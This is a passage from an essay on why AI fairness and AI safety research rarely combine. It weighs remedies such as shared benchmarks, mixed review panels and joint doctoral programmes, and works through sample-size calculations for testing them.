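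The second edition came out in February 2026 and involved over 100 experts, with an advisory panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, according to a press release in Vietnam Investment Review (2026). The press release describes the report's subject as the capabilities of general-purpose AI, "emerging risks" and safeguards. Researchers documented the risk of discrimination years ago, so a report focused on emerging risks has less reason to discuss it. The criticism may therefore fit the second edition better than the first.

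A report that covers both fields is valuable to governments, but working on one probably leads few people to combine them in their own research. An expert on fairness can write the section on bias, an expert on AI control can write the section on control, and an editor can join the two without either expert having to learn the other's methods.

A report of this size would also distort a co-authorship network. If it had 100 authors, 50 from each field, it would create

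$$\frac{100 \times 99}{2} = 4{,}950$$

links between them, and 2,500 of those would cross from one field to the other. Roytburg and Miller's network contains only conference papers, so it avoids this problem. Anyone who wants to know whether the report led to more hybrid work should instead count later papers by small groups of contributors who had not written together before.

### The remedies researchers have proposed

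Roytburg and Miller recommend shared benchmarks, joint venues and research that combines methods. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh ask whether joint doctoral programmes, shared standards for peer review or groups that test AI systems together would work best, but they do not endorse an answer. Researchers have already tried some of these ideas on a small scale.

| Remedy | Related attempt | What a trial could count |
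|---|---|---|
| Shared benchmarks | Yoon, Park and Ritter's comparison of lost helpfulness and added protection across languages | Models that improve on both measures |
| Joint tracks with mixed review panels | The fairness and alignment workshop that Dieng announced | Hybrid papers submitted, accepted and later cited by both fields |
| Combined methods | Karvonen and Marks on hiring; Huang and colleagues on public principles | Results that specialists in both fields use |
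| Joint doctoral programmes | The clinics that Andrus and colleagues proposed | Graduates' later papers in each field |
| Shared review standards | AIES's request for explicit methodological commitments | Agreement between reviewers from the two fields on the same papers |

Roytburg and Miller's example of a shared benchmark would require a model both to resist jailbreaks and to treat groups fairly. Its effect would depend largely on how it combined the two scores. Suppose one model scores 98 for resistance and 60 for fairness, and another scores 80 and 75. Averaging the scores would put the first model ahead, by 79 to 77.5, so its developers could continue to neglect fairness. Using each model's lower score would put the second ahead, by 75 to 60. Even then, a company could assign each half of the benchmark to a different team and improve the model without any researcher working in both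 fields.

One proposal for joint venues would require technical researchers and social scientists to write papers together. This rule doesn't quite match the gap between safety and fairness that it is meant to close. A computer scientist and a sociologist who both study fairness would satisfy it without involving anyone from safety. Karvonen and Marks's study of hiring combines the two fields but would fail the rule because both authors are technical. Some teams would also add a social scientist's name to a finished paper just to meet the requirement.

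Mixed review panels are more promising. Suppose a paper needs the approval of two reviewers. A reviewer approves 60% of specialised papers from their own field, 30% of those from the other field and 50% of hybrid papers. If reviewers decide independently, the chances of acceptance are:

| Type of paper | Two reviewers from the same field | One reviewer from each field |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised | 36% | 18% |
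| Hybrid | 25% | 25% |

A specialised paper does better than a hybrid one when all the reviewers come from its own field, but the hybrid paper does better with a mixed panel, even though no reviewer has become more generous. Reviewers would still reject most weak hybrid papers. If each reviewer approved only 40% of hybrid papers, a mixed panel would accept 16% of them, slightly less than the share of specialised papers it would accept.

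Mixed review panels would halve specialists' chances of acceptance, so many specialists would send their papers elsewhere. A conference that used mixed panels for everything could lose the audience that made it worth attending. It would be safer to use them for one joint track and have specialists review the specialised papers.

### How to test a remedy

The cleanest test would use a programme with more good applicants than places. The organisers of a joint doctoral workshop, for instance, could choose at random among equally qualified students and follow both those admitted and those rejected for several years. This would avoid comparing participants with people who never applied, since those who seek out such programmes are already unusual.

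The main difficulty is that hybrid papers are rare. If a share $p_0$ of the students without a place would publish one anyway, and the workshop raises this share to $p_1$, the number of students needed in each group is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)]}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}.$$

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the usual 5% significance test and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If the workshop raised the share from 3% to 10%, which would be a remarkable success, the organisers would need about 190 students in each group to detect the change. A workshop with 30 places a year would take more than six years to enrol that many, and the last students would then need time to publish.

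They could get an answer sooner by measuring a more common outcome, such as whether students find a co-author from the other field. If 40% of the students with a place did so, compared with 20% of those without a place, about 80 students in each group would be enough to detect the difference, which would take fewer than three years of workshops. Finding a co-author is only a step towards hybrid work, but if a programme didn't help more students do that, its organisers would have little reason to expect it to produce hybrid researchers later.
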